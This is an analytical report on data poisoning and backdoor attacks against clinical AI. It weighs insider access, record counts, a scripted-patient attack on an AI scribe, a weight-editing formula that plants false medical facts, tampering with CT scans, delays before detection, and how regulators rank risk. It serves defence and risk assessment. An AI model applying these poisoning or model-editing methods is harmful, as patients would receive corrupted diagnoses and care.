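The experiment shows that an attacker can make a detector miss pneumonia in a chosen group without altering any images. But the attacker best placed to do this is someone who can edit reports or exported labels, such as an analyst. The researchers also poisoned the validation data, so a hospital that checked each group's results against labels from the same archive might not notice the problem.

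An attacker who can't change labels could try a clean-label attack, which uses altered images that keep their correct labels. For a case study in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), researchers used an optimisation method to design 50 such images for a classifier of tissue slides. This goes well beyond routine hospital work. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that images designed for one network often fail on another, which is a problem for the routine insider, who knows only the general type of network in use.

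### Will the hospital train on the planted record?

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a framework for assessing security risks, lists three preconditions for poisoning: access to the training data or pipeline, planned retraining or fine-tuning, and a lack of filtering. It joins them with "or", but the PACS insider needs all three, because they must be able to add the image, the hospital must retrain, and no filter may remove the image first.

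Even without a security filter, developers leave out much of an archive. When Kulkarni and colleagues prepared the 377,110 images in MIMIC-CXR-JPG for testing, they dropped side views and images with missing demographic details, which left 230,711, or 61%. They trained on 70% of their main collection. A developer who took both steps with MIMIC-CXR-JPG would train on about 43% of the original images.

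Suppose a hospital trains its model on 40% of the records an attacker plants. The attacker then has to plant 625 to get 250 into the training data, as calculated earlier. Over a year with 250 working days, that is two or three a day. An attacker who planted only the 250 to 300 images in the pneumonia scenario would get 100 to 120 of them into the training data.

Planting 625 records puts 250 into training only on average. If the hospital selected each record independently, the attacker would have to plant about 680 to be 95% sure of getting at least 250 into training. But developers often select by patient, date or type of scan, so many of the planted records could be included or left out together. An attacker who knew the selection rules could choose images that met them, but the routine insider has no access to the training system and can't check how many planted records were used.

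### Who makes the trigger appear later?

A backdoor attack also requires control of the finished model's inputs. The clinicians and nurses that Chang and colleagues describe have this control, but they can't poison the training data. Abtahi and colleagues describe an insider who can poison the training data but can't alter the system that processes patients' scans. As described, neither attacker could carry out both steps of an attack that uses an artificial trigger.

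Chang and colleagues point out that attackers can work together and combine their access. The attacker in the researchers' backdoor experiments is a cybercriminal with partial control of both training and test data, for example through a virus in the hospital's data storage. A radiology technician might also be able to place a mark in an image, but only for patients they scan themselves.

If the attack targets a patient trait, the attacker doesn't have to add a trigger. Kulkarni and colleagues note that networks can often predict a patient's demographics from an image, so the trait is already in the X-ray. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* likewise describes backdoors that respond to patient attributes.

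But clean records of patients with the same trait counteract the attack. People aged 60 to 80 made up 23% of Kulkarni and colleagues' main collection. If one in five of this group's X-rays showed pneumonia, the training set would contain about 850 such cases, and the experiment's lowest dose, 5%, would be about 43 changed labels. A dataset of a million images with the same mix of patients would contain 46,000 such cases, and 5% would be 2,300. The pneumonia scenario's 250 images would equal only about 0.5% of those 46,000 cases.

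The number of records an attacker needs is therefore linked to the access they have. The pneumonia scenario assumes that the attacker needs as few records as in an attack with an artificial trigger, and as little access as in an attack on a patient trait. None of the imaging experiments described here shows that both are possible together.

### Scripted patients and an AI scribe

In the scribe scenario, the attackers need no access to hospital computers. They recruit 200 to 500 people to book appointments across a health system over 12 to 18 months. Abtahi and colleagues call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many.

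1. Each recruit follows a script. In the review's example, people from one demographic group describe unusual heart symptoms, say that it is probably just stress, and mention that the trouble began after a change of diet.
2. An AI scribe, software that writes notes from a consultation, puts the story into the EHR.
3. The health system later retrains its clinical models on these notes.
4. The models learn to take such symptoms less seriously in similar patients.

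This design avoids the PACS insider's problems of falsifying labels and inserting a trigger. If the recruits are healthy, their tests will probably be normal, and the doctor will correctly record that they have no heart disease, which is the label the attackers want. Real patients may later use the same phrase about diet, which would act as the trigger.

The phrase must still reach the note intact. Abtahi and colleagues assume that the scribe records the conversation faithfully, but a scribe that summarises could drop or reword a remark about diet. Real patients with heart disease may also say that their symptoms began after a change of diet, and their records would counteract the attack.

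The closest experiment is Xia and colleagues' attack on counselling models, but their attackers wrote both sides of each conversation, whereas the recruits control only their own. Their 500 poisoned conversations also gave a poisoning rate of at least 9.5%, compared with under 0.1% here. If each recruit made one visit and the health system used 40% of the notes, only 80 to 200 notes would reach the training data.

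The review's table of scenarios lists the cost of this attack as US $50,000 to $200,000, but its text gives 200 to 500 people at $100 to $400 each, which comes to $20,000 to $200,000. The preprint's table also has the $50,000 minimum, but the preprint gives no cost per person.

Health researchers have similarly sent actors to doctors to measure the quality of care. In *Unannounced standardized patients*, Zabar, Hanley and colleagues (2014) paid theirs $25 an hour. Each actor trained for four hours to play the patient and three to assess the clinic, and the average visit lasted 39 minutes. An attacker could skip the assessment training, but paying $25 an hour for the other four hours would use up the whole $100 before the recruit saw a doctor. The table's minimum of $50,000 therefore looks more realistic than the text's $20,000. Neither estimate gives a separate figure for the cost of the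 medical visits.

Individual actors posing as patients were convincing. For *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care*, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) arranged 217 visits by actors to primary care practices in New Jersey and asked the clinicians afterwards whether they had seen an actor. The clinicians had suspected an actor in 19 of the visits and believed the patient was real in 73, and they didn't reply about the rest. In Zabar and colleagues' study, an average of 22% of the junior doctors reported detecting the actor, mostly after the visit and often after talking to colleagues. Staff in both studies knew that actors would come at some point, so doctors with no warning might notice even fewer. Ten trained actors consulted doctors online for *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, and no doctor voiced any suspicion.

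Organising the visits was harder. Schwartz and colleagues took 22 months to complete 217 visits, and Zabar and colleagues' greatest scheduling problem was the actors' availability. Both teams also had inside help. Zabar and colleagues' actors had clinic cards and mock insurance details, while each practice in New Jersey had a staff member who made sure uninsured actors were seen. Attackers would have no such help and would have to trust hundreds of recruits to keep quiet.

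The New Jersey practices also blanked out the actors' records to keep them out of billing and quality statistics, which implies that the visits would otherwise have counted as real. This supports one part of the scenario. But when Schwartz and colleagues compared recordings of the visits with the clinicians' notes, they found that the notes included tasks nobody had performed and left out others that had taken place. The record therefore doesn't always match what a patient acts out, although an AI scribe may make different mistakes.

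Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence in this scenario as low and say it has no precedent. In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi called it hypothetical and said it was useful for showing that poisoned data can enter through trusted documentation.

### Other attackers

Other threat models assume attackers with very different powers. The table summarises what each could typically do.

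| Attacker | Control of training records | Control of labels or answers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician with PACS access | Adds images | Usually none | Getting the false label |
| Analyst or research coordinator | Changes exported data | Often possible | Few people have this access |
| Recruited patient | Adds a visit | Indirect, through the doctor | Organising hundreds of people |
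| Feedback annotator | Rates or compares answers | Yes | Supplying enough of the feedback |
| Cybercriminal | Depends on the system they enter | Depends on the system | Breaking in unnoticed |
| Author of web text | Publishes text | Writes the text itself | The developer's filters |
| Publisher of a dataset | Changes any record | Yes | Persuading others to use the copy |
| Vendor | Can control all training data | Yes | Keeping customers' trust |
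| Someone who edits a finished model | Needs none | Needs none | Getting a hospital to install the model |

**Patients and organisations outside the hospital.** Chang and colleagues say that patients could falsify information about themselves, particularly in telemedicine, perhaps to hide a stigmatised condition or move up a surgery waiting list. This changes the model's answer for one patient, but the false information could also enter later training data. The attacker in the scribe scenario uses this route deliberately. Chang and colleagues suggest that insurers and similar organisations may have the strongest financial motive, but these organisations have little access and would probably need a partner.

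**Feedback annotators.** Rando and Tramèr's annotator could put a secret word in the requests. A clinician who rates answers about real patients doesn't write the case, and so may be unable to add such a word. The scenario with a clinical language model uses natural details of a patient's case as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to add anything to the case. Its 100 to 200 poisoned examples would be 2% to 20% of the feedback, a range that includes the 3% to 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed.

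*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) assumes that an attacker can influence the public text used for training, and that the developer can neither detect the poison nor remove it through later training. This is a useful worst case for theory, but a poor guide to what most web authors can do. Graf and colleagues estimate that only about 0.13% of attempts to plant text in web comments would succeed.

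Some attackers publish the dataset themselves. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), the attacker downloads an open dataset, alters it and uploads the new version. AI agents working for honest scientists then analyse the false data, and the scientists publish the results. This doesn't change the AI model, so it isn't poisoning in the sense used here, but the same method could be used to poison training data. The attacker could alter as many records and labels as they liked, so their success would depend less on how many records they needed to alter than on whether developers chose their copy over the original.

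**Vendors.** According to Chang and colleagues, security researchers usually assume that a company providing a hospital's machine-learning service runs the model correctly but may try to learn private information. Abtahi and colleagues drop that assumption in their vendor scenario, where poisoned records affect 50 to 200 institutions. Their count of 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned records is hard to interpret, because an attacker who controls a vendor's training process could add many more or change the model directly.

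Han and colleagues, in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, consider an attacker who changes the weights of a finished model and passes it on. Hospitals may be exposed to this attack because developers download open models from public repositories, fine-tune them and upload the new versions for others to use.

The attack treats one layer of the network as a store of facts. The layer's weights, W, turn a list of numbers that represents a subject, k, into another list that represents what the model associates with it. If k stands for insulin, the result might lead the model to say that insulin treats high blood sugar. The attacker calculates a result v* that leads to a false statement instead, then changes the weights to

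W* = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying W* by k gives exactly v*, so the layer produces the false association. The matrix C is meant to limit the effect on other subjects.

Han and colleagues tested the method on 1,025 biomedical facts, using models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The false statements became much more likely, even with reworded prompts, while the models' general ability to predict text stayed the same. The researchers also fine-tuned models on the false statements as a stand-in for data poisoning, and this worked less well than editing the weights. The comparison doesn't cover an attacker who hides records in a large training set, because the fine-tuning used the false statements directly and changed only selected weights.

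A hospital can check for this kind of tampering by comparing a digital fingerprint of its copy of the model with one from the developer. The same check can't reveal poisoned training records, because the developer's own model would already have been trained on them.

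## What real cases show about insiders and delay

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone poisoning a clinical model. Abtahi and colleagues describe the eight scenarios in their review as projections. Abtahi told Karolinska Institutet in February 2026 that the review did not mean such attacks were already happening.

Recent incidents involving hospitals and AI were a leak and a misuse of data, not data poisoning. Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*, describes the leak, in which an employee put patient data into an unapproved AI tool. Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, covers the misuse, at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York.

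The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A well-made backdoor leaves a model's performance on clean inputs almost unchanged, so a hospital may never learn that it has one. In addition, the main statistics on healthcare security count stolen and leaked data but mostly leave out altered records.

### What insiders do with patient data

The telecoms company Verizon compiles security incidents from almost a hundred organisations. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 1,438 healthcare breaches, most of them from late 2024 to late 2025. Outsiders were behind 81% of the breaches and insiders behind 19%, or about 270.

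Most of those insiders made a mistake. Verizon analysed staff errors in 186 of the healthcare breaches, so an insider could have misused data on purpose in at most about 90, or 6% of the total. According to The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, about 40% of the errors involved sending data to the wrong person, about 25% were losses, and about 20% were badly configured systems.

Across all industries, Verizon counted 766 breaches in which insiders deliberately misused their access, just under 4% of the total. The motive was convenience in 60% of them, as when an employee emails work files to a personal account. Money was the motive in 33%, and a grudge, probably the motive closest to sabotage, played a part in 4%. Verizon's examples involve people taking or mishandling data, often to use it in their next job.

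The insider share varies widely even between Verizon's reports. An earlier Verizon study, summarised in *Verizon 2018 Protected Health Information Data Breach Report* (Dissent, 2018), found that insiders were involved in 58% of 1,368 healthcare incidents, about three times the share in the 2026 report. Neither figure can be used as the probability that a staff member would tamper with records.

US government data show a similar split between large and small breaches. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* lists 663 breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 500 people, and 81% of them involved hacking or another IT incident. Organisations also reported 74,299 smaller breaches, which affected fewer than five people each on average. Most often, these smaller breaches involved unauthorised access or disclosure, and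 the data were on paper.

Few breaches involve the systems an insider would need to poison data. Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends* reports that 4.6% of the year's large breaches involved unauthorised access to electronic medical records.

### Why altered records rarely appear in the statistics

Verizon counts an event as a breach only if someone outside the permitted group obtained data. An employee who altered a thousand scans and disclosed none would have caused an "incident" but not a breach. The healthcare data contain only 54 such incidents, and those include every other kind of attack without a confirmed disclosure. So Verizon's figures can't include many cases of tampering without disclosure, although they cover only what someone noticed and reported.

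HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, has a similar gap. According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, a breach is the "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" of patient data in a way the law does not permit. The definition does not mention alteration. To judge whether a breach has compromised the data, an organisation must consider, among other things, who received the data and whether anyone actually viewed them, but it does not have to consider whether anyone changed them.

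A hospital that caught an employee altering records might still report it, because the employee would probably have accessed or used the data improperly. But the public list would not show whether the employee had altered records or only read them. TechTarget (2026) gives the list's categories as hacking, unauthorised access or disclosure, loss and theft, and both acts would count as unauthorised access or disclosure. That category had 14 of the 189 large breaches reported in 2026 by 9 June.

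Prosecutions for falsifying patient records could provide better evidence, because a court has to establish who changed what and when. They would still be an imperfect guide to poisoning, because falsifying a chart to hide a mistake takes only a few changed entries, while poisoning a model may take hundreds of records that all push it in the same direction.

### Altered CT scans

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, carried out the closest thing to a field test of tampering with medical images. With a hospital's permission, they entered its radiology department at night and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the image archive (PACS). They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images on their way to the archive. The hospital's system sent the images in readable form, even over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted.

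The researchers tested the effect of tampering separately, on scans from a public collection. They built software that adds lung tumours to a scan or removes them, and asked three radiologists to diagnose 80 scans without telling them that 60 had been altered. The radiologists found cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours. They missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans from which the software had removed it. (The paper's own summaries put the second figure at 94% in one place and 95.8% in another, compared with the 90% that these counts give.)

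None of the radiologists suspected tampering, though one noticed noise in one scan. When the researchers told them about the attack and showed them 20 more scans, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients whose scans had tumours added and 87% of those whose scans had tumours removed. The results section gives slightly higher figures, 70% and 90%.

When the researchers used a cruder method, pasting real tumours into healthy scans, a radiologist who was looking for fakes identified all ten but also wrongly called three of ten genuine scans fake.

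Mirsky and colleagues show that an expert can miss the changes in an altered scan, so a radiologist's review can't be relied on to find false images in an archive. But they did not train a model on the altered scans, and it is unclear how much harm such training would do. If software removes a tumour before the radiologist sees the scan, the radiologist will report that the lungs are clear, which is true of the altered image, so a model trained on that image and report learns little that is false.

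The attacker in the hospital test also does more than a routine insider could, so the test is better evidence about someone who can tamper with the network.

If the scanner digitally signed each file, any later change would invalidate the signature and quickly reveal this kind of tampering. The standard format for medical images already supports signatures, but in 2019 Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any PACS use them. A signature would not protect against a false report attached to a genuine scan.

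### The review's estimates of delay

There is little public evidence of how long tampering with clinical data goes unnoticed. Verizon says that insider breaches are hard to detect as they happen, because the employee is using access that the job requires. Reviewing employees' system activity when they resign has uncovered many breaches that might otherwise have stayed hidden until someone misused the data. But most of these breaches involved taking data, not altering it, and Verizon gives no typical delay for them.

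Abtahi and colleagues therefore estimate the delays in their scenarios by expert judgement. They describe the estimates as inherently uncertain and meant for planning.

| Target | Estimated delay | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling agent | 3–6 months | Bias looks like optimisation |
| Pneumonia detector | 6–12 months | The effect blends in with retraining |
| Language model for clinical decisions | 6–12 months | Bias looks like clinical variation |
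| Shared pathology classifier | Over 1 year | The source is hard to trace |
| Crisis triage model | Over 1 year | Nobody can audit it during the crisis |
| Vendor's foundation model | Over 1 year | Hospitals trust the vendor |
| AI scribe and later models | Over 1 year, or never | The visits look legitimate |
| Organ allocation model | 3–5 years | Few patients and late outcomes |

The review's abstract gives 6 to 12 months as the common range for delays, but only two of the eight scenarios have that estimate, and five have a longer one. The review also gives 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems in general and "often 12-24+ months" in its conclusions. A hospital that quotes one of these figures should say which attack it refers to.

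Abtahi and colleagues give only one real example of a long delay, and it did not involve an attack. For decades, US doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that adjusted for race, which delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until the adjustment was removed in 2022. The case shows how long a harmful rule can last, but it is weak evidence of how long a hidden one would go unnoticed, because anyone could read the adjustment in the formula.

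### How many cases it takes to see a change

Part of the delay can be calculated. Suppose a pneumonia detector used to find 90% of the cases in one group of patients, and after retraining it finds 80%. A hospital that compares the two periods needs enough confirmed cases to distinguish a real fall from chance. For an 80% probability of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each period is about

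n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% probability. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the fall.

The hospital needs about 200 confirmed cases from before the change and 200 from after it. If it already has the first 200 and the group produces five cases a week, collecting the second 200 takes 40 weeks. That is within the estimate of 6 to 12 months, but other assumptions give very different answers.

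| Assumption | Cases needed after the change | Time at five cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | About 200 | 40 weeks |
| It falls only to 85% | About 680 | 2.6 years |
| It falls to 50% | About 20 | 4 weeks |
| It falls to 80%, and the hospital checks ten groups | About 330 | 66 weeks |
| It falls to 80%, and the hospital knows the old rate exactly | About 86 | 17 weeks |

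The fourth row uses a stricter significance level of 0.5%, because a hospital that tests ten groups at 5% has a good chance of a false alarm in at least one. The number of cases matters as much as the size of the fall. With one case a week, detecting the fall in the first row would take nearly four years.

These figures may also be too optimistic, because someone has to confirm each case independently of the model. If doctors trust the detector and do no further tests when it reports a clear X-ray, many missed cases will never be counted.

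The hospital could, however, check the model without waiting for new patients, by running the old and new versions on the same archived X-rays before it starts using the new one. If the new version missed ten in every hundred confirmed cases that the old version caught, and caught none that the old version missed, about 80 confirmed cases would be enough to show the difference. Abtahi and colleagues propose a similar check, in which radiologists review cases where the current version disagrees with earlier ones, but nobody has tested it in a clinic.

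This comparison would work best against an untriggered attack on a group of patients. It could fail if the attacker had also corrupted the archive's labels. It would also not reveal a backdoor whose trigger was absent from the archived images. Inspecting the training data might reveal such a backdoor, though inspection has the limits described earlier.

The organ allocation estimate depends more on waiting for outcomes than on a shortage of patients. Surgeons in the United States perform about 40,000 transplants a year, so a group that received 1% of them would provide 200 cases in six months. If the hospital or regulator judged the model by three-year survival, it would have to wait three more years for results. But the attacker in this scenario wants to steer organs towards certain centres or patients, and a change in who receives organs would be visible much sooner than a change in survival.

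### Do privacy laws delay detection?

Abtahi and colleagues attribute part of the delay to HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Their argument is strongest for the scribe scenario, because each recruited patient's visit looks normal on its own and the hospital could only find the pattern by comparing many patients. They say that both laws restrict such comparisons without consent or a clear legal basis, and that only these comparisons can produce the evidence that would justify an investigation. They add that most US institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules.

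Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues (2026) write in *Veneno digital*, an article for the Spanish press, that detection would require comparing thousands of patients across different health centres, and that the law restricts this kind of monitoring.

The review itself supports much of the opposing case. According to the review, both laws permit data processing for health care operations and legitimate security interests, and the difficulties are operational hurdles "rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

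The text of HIPAA supports that concession. Section 164.506 lets a hospital use patient data for its own health care operations without asking each patient. Section 164.501 defines those operations to include quality assessment, auditing, and fraud and abuse detection. Checking a model's accuracy by patient group easily fits that definition, and searching for coordinated fake visits probably does too.

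HIPAA's Security Rule goes further and requires hospitals to keep audit controls, review activity on their systems and protect electronic records from improper alteration. The HHS Office for Civil Rights named activity review and audit controls among the main areas for improvement in its 2024 investigations. At least some US hospitals therefore monitor less than the law requires.

The GDPR is less straightforward. Abtahi and colleagues cite Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing for legitimate interests, and a recital to the law lists network and information security as one such interest. But public authorities can't rely on that provision when carrying out their official tasks, so many public hospitals would need a different legal basis. Health data also require an exception under Article 9. Abtahi and colleagues cite Article 9(2)(i), which covers the quality and safety of health care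 but applies only where EU or national law provides for it, so what the GDPR allows could differ between countries.

Article 22, which they also cite, is a weaker obstacle because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Software that flags a record for staff to check does not normally make such a decision. The article could apply if the hospital used the result to refuse someone an appointment without human review.

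Hospitals can also do many useful checks without identifiable data from each other. Suppose ten hospitals use the same version of a pneumonia detector, and each sees five confirmed cases a week in the group at risk. If they shared only the number of cases and the number the detector missed, they would reach 200 cases in four weeks, while one hospital alone would take 40 weeks. Very small counts can sometimes identify a patient, but the hospitals could combine several weeks of counts before sharing them.

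Shared totals would not expose the scribe attack, because detecting it requires linking what different patients said. Abtahi and colleagues point out that anti-discrimination law and medical ethics also limit how a hospital can respond to a suspicious pattern of visits. It can't use similar symptoms as a reason to turn away patients from one demographic group, but it could keep the notes from their visits out of the training data while someone checks them.

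## How the estimates are used to rank clinical systems by risk

A hospital can't protect every clinical model equally well, so it has to decide which to protect first. Abtahi and colleagues give each of their eight hypothetical attacks a priority and a set of defences. The priorities mostly follow how much harm an attack could do. The number of poisoned records and the access required seem to have little influence, although they take up much of the review.

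### The review's priorities

The table combines the priorities with the authors' own ratings of how confident they are in each scenario.

| Target | Priority | Confidence | Main defence proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology classifier trained by several institutions | Critical | Medium | Robust aggregation |
| Organ allocation model | Critical | Low | Checking the origin of past records |
| Crisis triage model | Critical | Low | Staff can override the model |
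| Vendor's foundation model | Critical | Medium | Tracking the model's origin |
| Pneumonia detector | High | Medium | Input checks and spectral signatures |
| Language model for clinical decisions | High | Medium | Audit of the fine-tuning data |
| Operating-room scheduling agent | High | Medium | Audit of the reward function |
| AI scribe and later models | High | Low | Analysis of patterns over time |

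"Critical" means hospitals should put the defences in place immediately. Nothing in the table ranks below "high", so a hospital with a small budget can't use the table to decide what to leave until later.

None of the eight scenarios has a high confidence rating, which would require direct support from studies relevant to health care. A medium rating means the support comes from similar studies in related fields, and a low rating means the scenario is an extrapolation with significant uncertainty. Two of the four critical scenarios have a low confidence rating.

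A low confidence rating describes the evidence, not the probability of an attack, and the evidence depends partly on which systems researchers have studied. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 41.1% of the security studies on healthcare AI concerned diagnosis from images, and 2% concerned predicting the risk of disease. An organ allocation model could be easier to poison than an X-ray model even if no one has shown it. But a hospital that spends money guarding against a low-confidence scenario is relying more on the authors' judgement than on experiments.

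### What decides the priority

Abtahi and colleagues explain that they class life-or-death decisions as critical, and name organ allocation, crisis triage and the vendor's model. They don't explain why the pathology classifier is also critical. Missed cancers and missed pneumonias can both kill patients, yet the pneumonia detector is rated only "high". Perhaps the pathology classifier is rated higher because its scenario involves 20 to 50 institutions, but the review doesn't give the number of institutions affected as a criterion.

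The review has no formula that combines the poisoning count, the access and the harm. The count doesn't explain the ranking, because the clinical language model, whose attacker needs only 100 to 200 poisoned examples, ranks below the vendor's model, where the assumed count is 1,000 to 2,000. Access doesn't explain it either. Abtahi and colleagues consider a routine insider the most feasible attacker, yet the three scenarios that clearly involve one are all in the lower group. The scribe scenario is also in that group, although they think the attack might never be discovered.

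Ranking by severity is reasonable when nobody can estimate how likely an attack is. But the figure of 100 to 500 records then does little to support the ranking. If every attack took ten times as many records, the same decisions would still put patients' lives at risk.

The ranking also doesn't cover who should act. A hospital can't secure a vendor's training process or an allocation network's archive, and it controls only its own part of a federation, but it can audit the data it uses to fine-tune its own language model. A single hospital may therefore do better to spend money on protecting some of the "high" systems than most of the "critical" ones. Abtahi and colleagues do expect security teams to adapt the priorities to the systems they run.

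### Exploitability and patient harm

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more explicit method for medical devices in general. Its 2016 guidance on devices already in use asks manufacturers to judge how easily someone could exploit a vulnerability and how badly a patient could be hurt as a result. Harm ranges from negligible, such as temporary discomfort, to catastrophic, meaning death. The manufacturer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The guidance uses exploitability in place of probability, which is hard to estimate for a deliberate attack.

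The FDA suggests rating exploitability with a tool such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams in many industries use to score software flaws from 0 to 10. The non-profit MITRE wrote a rubric for medical devices, with questions that help an assessor choose CVSS values in a clinical setting.

The pneumonia scenario shows what such a score captures. Suppose a technician can reach the PACS over the hospital network with an ordinary account, needs no help from anyone else, and can corrupt the training data without exposing or blocking any of it. In version 3 of CVSS, the score has two parts:

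- exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84;
- impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60.

The four decimals in the exploitability formula stand for network access, low complexity, an ordinary account, and no need for another person to act. The 0.56 stands for a serious loss of data integrity. The total, rounded up to one decimal place, is 6.5, which is medium severity. If the attack required an administrator's account, the 0.62 for an ordinary account would become 0.27 and the score would fall to 4.9.

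Access therefore clearly affects the score, but the scoring system has no field for the number of poisoned records. An assessor who thought planting 20,000 images was much harder than planting 250 could change the complexity from low to high, which would give a score of 5.3. Complexity has only those two settings, so 2,000 images and 200,000 would get the same score.

The base score also measures damage to data rather than harm to patients. A scheduling agent and an organ allocation model would score the same if the attacker needed the same access, which is why the FDA has manufacturers judge patient harm separately. CVSS is an awkward fit for a routine insider because it was designed for software flaws, and a technician who adds a false X-ray uses the system as intended.

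### Catalogues of attacks

NIST's taxonomy helps a hospital describe a threat precisely, but it doesn't rank clinical systems or set a number of poisoned records at which a threat becomes serious.

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI. Tamang used it to label the results of the X-ray experiment described earlier. The attack matched three entries: poisoning training data, eroding the integrity of a dataset, and planting a backdoor in a model. These labels let a security team file the finding alongside other threats, but they would be the same whether the attack used 47 poisoned X-rays or 471.

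Chang and colleagues come closer to a method for judging feasibility. They ask whether an attack is technically possible in a given area of medicine and what capabilities the attacker would need. Where nobody has tried the attack, they infer the answer from similar data and models and treat it as a hypothesis to test by experiment. For example, an attack that works on a model that classifies medical images will probably also work on one that locates abnormalities in them. Abtahi and colleagues' medium ratings rest on similar reasoning, but nobody has yet tested them in experiments on hospital systems.

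### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by their purpose. Developers of high-risk systems must meet a list of requirements, including those in Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* lists data and model poisoning among the attacks that developers must take measures to prevent. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the measures must suit the risks and circumstances, and that those against particular attacks apply "where appropriate".

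Abtahi and colleagues write that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing. Article 15 requires protection against poisoning but doesn't prescribe a test or a number of poisoned records that a system must withstand. Technical standards could specify both. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

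The wording of Article 15 also leaves some doubt about whether it covers insiders. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, but a radiology technician has permission to add images and is not obviously a third party. The list of attacks that follows includes data poisoning without specifying who carries it out, so a regulator could read it as covering staff. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions more generally.

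Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, this gives a further 12 months to makers of AI devices that need approval from an independent assessor. After a political agreement in May 2026, the law firm Taylor Wessing considered it settled that the Act's high-risk rules cover AI-enabled medical devices.

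Several things could still narrow Article 15's effect:

- **Older systems.** A device already on the market before the rules apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- **Overlapping rules.** The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection. It can limit several of the Act's requirements in those cases, including Article 15.
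- **A reform of the device rules.** The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the rules on medical devices and also change the AI Act's list of product laws. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that the reform could take medical devices out of the Act.

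The July amendment shows how that could happen. It moved machinery to another section of the list, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and Article 15 is not one of them. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote on the device reform in December.

The Act's categories differ from the review's priorities. Its separate list of high-risk uses includes triage of emergency patients, so the crisis triage model may have to comply by 2 December 2027, eight months before medical devices. The scheduling agent, which Abtahi and colleagues give a "high" priority, might fall outside the high-risk rules. Under the amendment, software used solely for non-safety aspects of service efficiency does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health.

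### Does any method use a poisoning count?

None of these methods uses the number of poisoned records to decide how serious a threat is.

| Method | What it considers | Role of the poisoning count |
|---|---|---|
| Abtahi and colleagues' priorities | Mainly the severity of harm | Listed for most scenarios, but not used in the ranking |
| FDA guidance | Exploitability and patient harm | None specified, but it could inform exploitability |
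| CVSS with MITRE's rubric | Access, complexity and damage | No field for it |
| NIST taxonomy | Goal, knowledge and capabilities | No threshold, and no ranking of systems |
| MITRE ATLAS | Technique used | None |
| Chang and colleagues' framework | Technical barrier and threat model | None |
| EU AI Act | Purpose of the system | None |

The number of poisoned records an attacker needs fits most naturally into the FDA's concept of exploitability, because planting more records takes more time and gives the hospital more chances to notice.

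### How a ranking changes with the count

Suppose an insider can plant five records per working day without attracting attention, and works 250 days a year. The table compares two of the review's targets, a pneumonia detector trained on a million images and a clinical language model fine-tuned on 5,000 feedback examples.

| Assumption about what the attack needs | Pneumonia detector | Clinical language model |
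|---|---|---|
| 250 records, whatever the dataset size | 250 records, 50 days | 250 records, 50 days |
| 2% of the training data | 20,000 records, 4,000 days | 100 records, 20 days |
| 5% of the training data | 50,000 records, 10,000 days | 250 records, 50 days |

If an attack needs a fixed number of records regardless of the size of the dataset, poisoning either system takes equally long, and the hospital has to rank them by how much harm an attack would do. A hospital that uses the detector on every chest X-ray and the language model only occasionally would probably put the detector first. If an attack needs 2% of the data instead, poisoning the detector would take 16 years, and the language model should come first even if an attack on it would do less harm.

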